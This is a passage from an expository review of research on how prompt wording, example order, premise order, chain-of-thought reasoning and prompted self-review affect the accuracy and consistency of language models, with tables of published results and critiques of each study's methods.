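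A rising limit means that later layers give a weaker guarantee. It does not show that the prompts have a growing effect, because the actual change in log-probability between any two prompts is a single number, whichever layer one uses to calculate the limit. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so they could be at most 2 apart, while a distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling. Part of the growth may reflect larger numbers in the later layers.

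They also ran a causal test by copying the hidden state from one prompt into the other partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, on the ARC-Challenge science questions, the log-probability of the right answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 nats without copying. The difference fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The hidden state therefore carries much of the effect of rewording. Some reduction was almost inevitable, though, since copying at the last layer would make the outputs identical in any model. The test also does not show why the two prompts produce different states.

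The account is more useful for comparing types of edit. Typos generally moved the hidden state furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu argue that this is because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The ordering fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

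Liu and Chu also report that the template usually affected the next token's score more than the question did. This probably reflects differences in reply format more than the model's knowledge. Only four of their twelve templates end with "Answer:", and five end right after the last option, so the weakness of log-likelihood scoring applies here too.

### Wording that goes with stable answers

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for words that go with stable performance. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and had a language model write ten variants of each, which gave 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and an LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean score and the standard deviation over its eleven versions, and fitted the line

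mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, in which prompts that perform better are also more stable.

The relationship is correlational, and much of it may follow from the scoring scale. If the eleven replies to an instruction average 98 out of 100, their scores cannot vary much, while an average of 75 leaves plenty of room. The instructions also describe different tasks, so an easy task could produce high, stable scores however the user phrases it.

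Many of the variants were not true paraphrases either. Some added irrelevant stories, and others introduced vague conditions such as "if applicable". The judge saw only the original instruction, so a reply that correctly followed a vaguer variant could lose points.

Xie and colleagues found that instructions with high, stable scores contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". To test whether this wording caused the difference, they had a program add it to 2,000 prompts for each of six types of task. For coding, the judge's mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. For health questions, the standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 83.5 to 81.5. More specific wording can therefore make the quality of answers more consistent without improving it. It can also change the request,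 for example by turning "sort a list" into an instruction to use a particular sorting algorithm.

### Facts learned in a single phrasing

A paraphrase may also fail because the model learned the fact from text that phrased it differently. In an experiment in *User as Engram* (2026), researchers wrote four facts into a small model, each under a single phrasing, and then asked about each fact in five other ways. The model answered 10 of the 20 questions correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the original phrasing. When the researchers wrote each fact under all five test phrasings, the model answered every question correctly, but this test included no new phrasings.

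Variety in training can also help a model use a fact more flexibly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models learned new facts either through repetition of each fact or through varied examples of it. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking after repetition, but only three or four points higher after varied examples. Models trained by repetition could often give a roughly correct answer but not an exact one, especially when they had to apply the fact or combine it with another. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study that controlled which facts appeared in which sentence templates during training, likewise found that low diversity can impair generalisation.

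This evidence is causal, because the researchers chose the training text, but it comes from small models or artificial settings. It is therefore plausible that a large model recalls a rarely mentioned fact only when the question resembles the sentences it learned from. To test this on a commercial model, researchers would need to know how its training text phrased each fact.

### Bayesian only on average

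Some researchers describe in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the demonstrations to update the probabilities it assigns to possible tasks. When examples are independent, like flips of a biased coin, a Bayesian prediction does not depend on their order. Seven heads and three tails lead to the same prediction in any sequence. A model whose predictions change when such examples are reordered therefore cannot be doing exact Bayesian inference.

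*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) proposed a related test. A Bayesian reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example drawn at random from its current beliefs. Chlon and colleagues accept that language models do not generally pass such tests, but argue that it is more useful to ask how much the failure matters.

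They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(b‖q) = Σ b(y) · ln(b(y) / q(y)), summed over all possible answers y

which is the average extra error from predicting with the probabilities q when the Bayesian probabilities are b. Let q₉ stand for the model's prediction under ordering g, and q̄ for the average prediction over all orderings. Then

average of KL(b‖q₉) over orderings = KL(b‖q̄) + J

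The term J is never negative, and it measures the average extra loss from using one arbitrary ordering instead of the average prediction across orderings. For example, suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and the model predicts 0.6 under one ordering and 0.8 under the other. Its average prediction is exactly right, so KL(b‖q̄) is zero. With a single ordering, the model still has an average extra loss of about 0.025 nats per prediction, all of it due to order.

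In tests with simple random sequences, the predictions of Qwen2.5 models were close to the Bayesian ones. After 256 coin-flip observations, the 7B model's average divergence for a single ordering was 0.020 bits. When Chlon and colleagues averaged over orderings, a slightly different version of the measure gave 0.002 bits. The match was worse with few observations. After four observations of a symbol with four possible values, even the averaged prediction was 0.12 bits off. Models are therefore only approximately Bayesian on average over orderings, and the approximation works best when there are many examples.

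There is less support for the claim outside such artificial tasks, because nobody can calculate the correct Bayesian prediction for an exam question. When Chlon and colleagues averaged predictions over 16 orderings of eight demonstrations on 1,200 MMLU questions, the average error of Qwen2.5-7B fell by only 0.002 nats and accuracy stayed at about 70%. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model was wrong on 319 of these under every ordering. Order mattered more when the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question. Averaging over different orders of the passages reduced error by about 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

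The argument provides a way to separate a model's general errors from the error added by one particular ordering, but the equation does not explain why order affects the output. J is never negative, however good or bad the predictions are, so a reduction in error from averaging is not evidence that a model is Bayesian.

### Stable answers without identical representations

It might seem that a model needs to ignore order internally to give stable answers. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs of the opposite. Each problem was a list of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and a question such as the value of G(F(3)). Tao gave 100 problems in 50 orderings each to 16 models with one to eight billion parameters. From the hidden states, Tao then calculated

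separation = variation between the average states of different orderings / variation among problems in the same ordering

A high separation value means that the model represents the orderings distinctly. More accurate models tended to have higher separation, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven irrelevant chains, and 0.62 for three-step problems. After adjusting for model size, the correlation for three-step problems fell to 0.47, which could be due to chance.

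As Tao points out, this evidence is correlational, so it does not show that representing order improves reasoning. A high ratio could also occur because a model represents different problems in similar ways, which makes the denominator small. Tao measured average accuracy, not how often a model's answers to the same problem agreed across orderings. A model that is right under nearly every ordering must give stable answers, but for weaker models accuracy is a poor measure of stability.

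Liu and Chu's equation also allows a model to represent two orderings differently and still give the same answer. The change in log-probability depends on the direction of Δh as well as its length. If two orderings produce hidden states that are far apart, but only in directions that don't affect the answer, the product of Δh and the gradient is close to zero and the answer stays the same. Training a model to represent every ordering identically may therefore be unnecessary, and it could remove information about position that the model needs for other tasks.

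## Chain-of-thought prompts and their examples

Writing out its reasoning before answering makes a model more accurate at arithmetic and usually less sensitive to rewording. It helps much less with recalling single facts. In the one controlled comparison that includes SimpleQA, reasoning hardly changed the number of right answers and mostly affected whether the model guessed.

A chain-of-thought prompt has more parts that can vary than an ordinary prompt. The demonstrations can come in any order, and their reasoning can be terse or detailed. The sentence that triggers the reasoning has many possible wordings. The question itself may state its facts in the order the solution needs them or in some other order. All of these affect the answer y through the reasoning z that the model writes first. For a prompt x,

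P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over all possible reasoning texts z

A different prompt can therefore change a model's reasoning without changing its answer. This happens often in arithmetic, where several methods give the same total. But when a model tries to recall who won an award, it has no calculation that would lead different lines of reasoning to the same answer.

### Who writes the demonstrations

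Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced chain-of-thought prompting, tested how much accuracy depends on the way the demonstrations are written. Three co-authors independently wrote reasoning for the same example questions, and the team ran Google's LaMDA 137B on each version with the examples in five random orders. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across orders, in per cent. SVAMP is another set of maths word problems. The sports task asks whether a sentence such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible, so the model has to recall that Moutinho plays soccer. In the coin task, the model tracks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it as it is.

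| Demonstrations | GSM8K | SVAMP | Sports | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 59.5 ± 3.0 | 49.0 ± 2.1 |
| Reasoning by author A | 14.3 ± 0.4 | 36.7 ± 0.4 | 85.8 ± 1.8 | 99.6 ± 0.3 |
| Reasoning by author B | 15.5 ± 0.6 | 35.2 ± 0.4 | 75.4 ± 2.7 | 77.5 ± 7.9 |
| Reasoning by author C | 17.6 ± 1.0 | 37.5 ± 2.0 | 81.1 ± 3.6 | 71.4 ± 11.1 |

All three versions beat demonstrations without reasoning on these tasks and on the four others that Wei and colleagues tried. On arithmetic, the order of the demonstrations made little difference. The gain also remained when the examples changed. LaMDA scored between 12.6% and 12.7% on GSM8K with three sets of examples drawn at random from the benchmark's training data, where crowd workers had written the reasoning.

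The gain from chain-of-thought prompting varied widely with who wrote the example reasoning, and no author's reasoning was best on every task. Author C's gave the highest score on GSM8K and the lowest on coin flips. A more concise version of author A's reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 14.3% to 11.1% but raised it on SVAMP from 36.7% to 38.7%. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

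The coin task shows that style and order can interact. Reordering barely affected accuracy with author A's reasoning, but it produced a standard deviation of 11 points with author C's. Wei and colleagues suggest that several demonstrations in a row with the same answer bias the model, which is the recency effect that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. But the three versions shared the same questions and answers, so author A's wording seems to have protected the model from that bias. (A score of 99.6% also leaves little room for variation.)

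The reasoning has to come before the answer. When the demonstrations gave the answer before the reasoning, accuracy was 6.1% on GSM8K, no better than without reasoning, and 63.0% on the sports task. If the demonstrations helped mainly by activating relevant knowledge, the order should have mattered less.

### Ten shuffles of the same demonstrations

LaMDA's scores varied little with the order of the examples, so Wei and colleagues tested every other model with the examples in a single order. Later researchers cited the LaMDA result as a reason to do the same. The result was a weak basis for a general rule, because LaMDA solved 14% of the problems and a score that low cannot fall far.

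Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, checked the claim on a stronger model. They shuffled Wei and colleagues' GSM8K demonstrations ten times and compared the worst score, 59.8%, with what they call an average of 63.1%. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompts are still sensitive to order. However, 63.1% is the score Wei and colleagues reported for OpenAI's Codex model in one order, so the comparison is between one arbitrary order and the worst of ten others.

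The lowest accuracy from ten shuffles overstates what a user would typically lose. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If 63.1% is close to the mean, a gap of 3.3 points implies a standard deviation of about two points. Most orders would then score within two points of the average, and half would score above it. This estimate is not far from the 1.4 points that Li and colleagues later found on GSM8K for newer models. Some of the spread must be chance, since random flips on 20% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would alone give a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

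Shum and colleagues also cite a 28.2-point gap between annotators A and C on coin flips, a symbolic task, as evidence of sensitivity to style. The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in example order, even with annotator C's wide spread, but it is the most extreme case in Wei and colleagues' results. On GSM8K, the same two annotators were 3.3 points apart in the opposite direction.

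The best length for a demonstration's reasoning depends on how complex the question is. Shum and colleagues found that Wei and colleagues' demonstrations, which mostly have three steps or fewer, worked well on simple GSM8K problems but poorly on complex ones. Demonstrations with nine steps did better on the complex problems and worse on the simple ones. Mixing lengths worked better than using only long demonstrations.

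### The sentence that starts the reasoning

In the version without demonstrations, a single sentence prompts the reasoning. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compares sixteen such sentences on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, using an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The table shows a selection.

| Trigger sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
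| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| None | 17.7 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

Accuracy with the nine sentences that encourage reasoning ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%. These sentences differ in meaning as well as wording, since some, such as "Let's think", don't mention steps. Those that explicitly mention steps or logic all scored between 70% and 79%, so changing the wording alone probably lowered this model's accuracy by up to eight points. "Let's think step by step" may have scored highest partly by luck, since it was the best of sixteen on one dataset. But its gain over no trigger is far too large to be luck, and the same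 sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

The wording of a second prompt also mattered. After the model had written its reasoning, Kojima and colleagues added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get an answer a program could read. They used similar phrases in the tests without reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. When they replaced the phrase with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, so the 42-point gain disappeared. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the 12.7% score was almost certainly due to answers in the wrong form.

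On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reasoning lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Without reasoning, the model chose "child's room", the reference answer. With reasoning, it correctly wrote that a child's room is likely to be in a house, but this extra step led it to choose "house" instead.

By 2024, the sentence "Let's think step by step" had lost most of its effect. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) added it to 750 hand-checked questions from five benchmarks and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy did not change. The only significant difference was a drop of 11.3 points for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA. With 30 combinations of model and benchmark, we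 would expect one or two significant results by chance.

This replication tests the effect of the trigger sentence more than the effect of reasoning, because newer chat models often write out steps without being asked. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters even without the trigger. That doesn't explain why Vaugrante and colleagues also found no gain for GPT-3.5, which often gave short answers by default. Another possible explanation is the choice of benchmarks. The replication included CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, the two on which Kojima and colleagues had found no reliable gain, but not GSM8K or MultiArith. With 150 questions per benchmark, it could also have missed a gain of several points for a single model, though probably not an average gain of more than two or three.

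### The order of facts in the question

Even without demonstrations or a trigger sentence, the facts in a question have an order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied its effect with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, such as "Alice is fum", and rules, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asks for a proof of a conclusion. The order of the rules has no logical significance. Chen and colleagues measured how far it departs from the order in which the proof uses the rules. For n rules, with s pairs in the opposite order,

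τ = 1 − 4s / (n(n − 1))

so τ is 1 when the rules follow the proof, about 0 for a random order and −1 for the exact reverse. The table gives the share of valid proofs for puzzles that need twelve rules, in per cent.

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
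| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. That order reveals the sequence of steps, so part of the drop with other orders comes from losing this hint. Among the other orders, GPT-4-turbo's scores differ by at most 8.5 points.

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented a fact that made it apply. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of the puzzles when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them and in 30% when that order was reversed.

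Chen and colleagues also rearranged the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.3% to 51.8%. These losses probably overstate the usual effect, because they found candidates for rewriting by having a program try different sentence orders until one made a model fail, so few gains could offset the losses. Their figures imply that, after the reordering, GPT-4-turbo missed about 21 problems it had solved before and solved one it had missed.

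Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws money, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it into smaller bills. The sentence about him losing ten bills on the way home comes after all of this. A careful reader can work out the sequence, but sentences in a story usually follow the order of events.

No order was consistently best in other tests. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers inferences that combine a generalisation with a statement about a particular case. On one type of inference, most GPT-4o models did better when the particular statement came first, while GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. On another type, the same change raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%.

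Newer models seem to handle reordered premises better. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes puzzles about who is in front of or behind whom, shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, although the correct answers stayed the same. Adding irrelevant premises turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

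Order still matters somewhat. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested four reasoning models on deciding whether all the logical conditions in a list can hold at once. Shuffling the conditions had a statistically significant effect on every type of problem. It helped on one type, perhaps because grouping related conditions had led the models to settle on a wrong structure early.

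The order of the lines in a chain of thought matters much less once the reasoning is finished. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning and had models extract an answer from them. On GPQA Diamond, neither GPT-OSS-120B nor DeepSeek-V3.1 lost any accuracy. Finished reasoning often contains the answer or most of what leads to it, so the model only has to find it. Order probably matters most while a model is still writing, when each step builds on the ones before.

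### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long reasoning by default, so neither demonstrations nor a trigger sentence is necessary. Faghih and colleagues tested how this reasoning affects consistency in six sizes of Qwen 3, an open model family from Alibaba that can run with long reasoning on or off. They used the same kinds of paraphrases as for the other models in their study. The table shows the mismatch rate between the original wording and the majority of the paraphrases. Each cell gives the percentage with reasoning off, then with it on.

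| Model size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

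In mathematics, reasoning made models of every size more accurate and more consistent. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 84.0% on GSM8K and from 58.9% to 90.3% on MATH. Some flips remained. The 32B model solved every MATH problem in its original wording, but for 2.1% of the problems (only three), most of its answers to the paraphrases were wrong. Faulty paraphrases could account for these cases.

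The results on TruthfulQA also favour reasoning, but they are less certain. Accuracy rose at every model size, including from 65.2% to 81.8% for the 32B model. However, that model was scored on only 275 questions with reasoning on, compared with 388 with it off, and gave about 225 right answers with reasoning and 253 without. If the missing questions were harder than average, their absence explains part of the gain. It cannot explain the result for the 1.7B model, which gave about 120 right answers with reasoning and 65 without, even though it was also scored on fewer questions with reasoning on.

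Faghih and colleagues conclude from averages over the four benchmarks that reasoning improves accuracy and consistency. But on SimpleQA, the purest test of recall among them, the mismatch rate rose with reasoning at four of the six model sizes. The next table gives the models' results on the original questions in per cent, again with reasoning off and then on.

| Model size | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
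|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.0 → 0.7 | 9.7 → 61.2 | 90.3 → 38.2 |
| 1.7B | 1.1 → 1.1 | 36.5 → 77.8 | 62.4 → 21.1 |
| 4B | 1.7 → 1.7 | 49.9 → 71.7 | 48.5 → 26.6 |
| 8B | 3.0 → 2.3 | 48.0 → 39.9 | 49.0 → 57.8 |
| 14B | 5.0 → 3.2 | 70.2 → 36.8 | 24.8 → 60.0 |
| 32B | 4.2 → 3.8 | 67.8 → 50.1 | 28.0 → 46.1 |

Reasoning added almost no right answers. This is unsurprising, because few SimpleQA questions take more than one step, and reasoning cannot recover a name that the model never learned. Reasoning did change how often the models guessed. The three smaller models attempted many more questions and got nearly all of the extra ones wrong, while the three larger models declined more often.

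With reasoning on, the 32B model's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 20.5%, but it was right under some wordings and not others on only 6.3% of the questions. Most of the remaining instability is therefore still switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

Written steps do improve recall when a question requires several facts. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought demonstrations raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA and from 80.5% to 95.4% on the sports task. The steps helped combine separate facts that PaLM had to have learned already. The benefit also depended on the model, since GPT-3's accuracy on StrategyQA stayed at about 65%.

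Reasoning might improve SimpleQA results more in a model that knows more of the answers, such as GPT-4.1, but Faghih and colleagues compared performance with and without reasoning only in Qwen 3. For the larger Qwen models, the practical benefit of reasoning was a drop in false answers, from 67.8% to 50.1% at 32B, which is useful to anyone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

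## Asking a model to check its answer or state its confidence

Asking a model to review its answers can lower its accuracy, because the model changes right answers as well as wrong ones. In one set of tests, a prompt telling GPT-4 to find problems with its answers lowered its accuracy by almost nine percentage points, while a neutral review prompt raised it by about half a point. A model's stated confidence is fairly stable when the prompt changes, but it can still be far from the actual rate of correct answers.

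### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Self-correction usually takes three steps. The model answers a question, reviews that answer in response to a second prompt, and gives a final answer based on the review in response to a third. Some versions combine the last two steps. The earlier text stays in the prompt, so the wording of the review request affects the probability of every token in the final answer.

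Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) · r − a · s

The review helps only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves whenever r is greater than s. One that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so r must be more than nine times s.

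Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, counted both kinds of change after short follow-up messages. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| Follow-up message | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again and change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 | −5 | 57.0% |
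| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | −8 | 55.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | −59 | 30.0% |

Implying that an answer was wrong led to more corrections and more new errors, but the model changed 60% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 15% of its wrong answers. This is to be expected with open questions, because the message doesn't include any hint of the right answer. A model that drops its first answer has to produce another, and most of the alternatives are wrong.

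The result did not depend on the exact wording. Tran tried 27 everyday rewordings of the follow-ups. Those that named no answer corrected an average of 2.6% of answers, while those that named the right answer corrected 27.5%. A follow-up that simply stated a plausible wrong answer made 77 of the 119 right answers wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B first got 81 questions wrong, and after four requests to answer again, it had corrected two. Starting a new chat corrected none, though this was a weak test because greedy decoding makes a repeated prompt likely to produce the same answer. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. Supplying a sentence retrieved from a document corrected 67% when the sentence contained the answer and 5% when it did not. The pattern suggests that Tran's models lacked the facts and that asking again could not supply them. These models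 had at most 32 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger ones.

### Three ways to ask for a review

In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models rarely improve their answers without outside feedback and often make them worse. They prompted the model to find problems with its answer and then improve the answer based on those problems.

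Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that this wording implies the first answer is wrong. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 has to choose where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly picks "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it writes that snakes also live in forests and near water. When told to improve the answer, it switches to "tropical forest".

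Liu and colleagues compared three sets of review prompts at a temperature of zero. The first was the "find problems" prompt from Huang and colleagues. The second asked the model to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect and to act accordingly. The third avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect" and asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, then answer the original question again. The table gives per cent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, and the average over six benchmarks, weighted by the number of questions in each. The average for Llama 3.1 8B covers only five because Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K result for it.

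| Model | Benchmark | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 84.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 66.0 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 75.2 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | All six | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | All six | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
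| Mistral 7B | All six | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five (no GSM8K) | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

There is strong evidence that "find problems" harms three of the four models, which lost between 6 and 12 points on average. Even with the apparently balanced second version, they lost between 1 and 2.5 points. Mistral 7B gained slightly under every version, perhaps partly because it had fewer right answers to lose.

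The evidence that neutral prompts help is much weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-correction is a universal ability of language models, but the average gains are about one point or less. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA was one question out of 1,221. About two fifths of its average gain comes from 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. Its score on these rose from 31% to 47%. The initial 31% was well below the 47% of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, so the review may have fixed the form of some answers rather than their content. The safest conclusion is that a neutral review does little harm.

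Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the model gives its verdict on its first answer before or after its reasons. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning. After it reviewed those answers, accuracy fell to 74.77% when the verdict came first and rose to 75.92% when the reasons came first. Each change is only about seven questions. But GPT-3.5 also scored 75.92% when it reasoned before its first answer and had no review. For a model that has not yet reasoned, a review may therefore be little more than a delayed chain of thought.

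The order may also explain why temperature affected the two OpenAI models differently. Raising it made self-correction less effective in GPT-3.5 but hardly affected GPT-4. If a model gives the verdict "correct" a probability of α at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it chooses that verdict with probability

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

With α = 0.7, the model gives the less probable verdict 30% of the time at T = 1, about 16% at T = 0.5, and almost never when T is close to zero. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, at a point when α is often far from 0 and 1. GPT-4 tended to give its reasons first, and these usually settle the verdict, so temperature has little effect. A low temperature helps only if the more probable verdict is usually right, as Liu and colleagues assume.

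### When the comparison favours the review

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks, and traced many reported successes to unfair comparisons.

Some experiments used the reference answers to decide which responses to revise. The review then never changes a right answer, so accuracy cannot fall, and even random guessing can look like self-correction. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right and picks another option at random whenever it was wrong. It would fix a third of its errors on average and reach 80%. A real user has no reference answers, so this gain would disappear in practice.

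Other experiments started from unnecessarily weak first answers, for instance because the review prompt contained useful instructions or information that the first prompt lacked. Kamoi and colleagues list Self-Refine, which repeatedly rewrites a draft, among the work with weak first prompts. Its gains may come partly from better prompting, which could have improved the answers without a review.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues may have this weakness too. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and suggest that larger models correct themselves better, because the 14B model's score on GSM8K rose from 74.5% to 88.6% with the neutral prompts. But the 3B model's first answers scored 85.2%. The 14B model is unlikely to be more than ten points worse at arithmetic, so something else probably lowered its first score. Even the "find problems" prompts raised the 14B model's score to 86.2%.

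A fair test of whether self-correction is worth using must also compare it with other uses of the same computing time, such as self-consistency, in which a program samples several answers and takes the most common. Kamoi and colleagues found that researchers often left out such comparisons. Without them, a small gain over the first answer does not show that a review is the best use of two extra prompts.

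### Answers that a model can check in parts

Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks whose answers can be split into parts. Their example is Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answers its own checking questions before it revises the draft. If a user asks for ten novelists born in Dublin, the model can turn each name on its list into a separate question, such as "Where was Bram Stoker born?". These questions are easier than the original request because the model no longer has to recall people who fit a description. An error about one novelist also need not affect the check on another.

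Imperfect checks can still improve such a list. If six of the ten names are right, and the checks keep 90% of the right names and remove 70% of the wrong ones, the revised list has an average of 5.4 right names and 1.2 wrong ones. The share of right names rises from 60% to about 82%, although some right names are lost.

Many factual questions can't be split into smaller, easier ones. To check whether Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model needs the same fact it needed to answer the original question. A check may still help if the model recognises a name more easily than it recalls one.

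Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested how much the benefit of self-correction depends on the task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was satisfiability, in which the model must find true or false values that make a logical formula true. The values can be hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Another task was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table gives, in per cent, the accuracy of the first answers and the share of all answers that the review corrected or made wrong. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview for satisfiability and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

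| Model | Satisfiability: first | Repaired | Spoiled | Exam: first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
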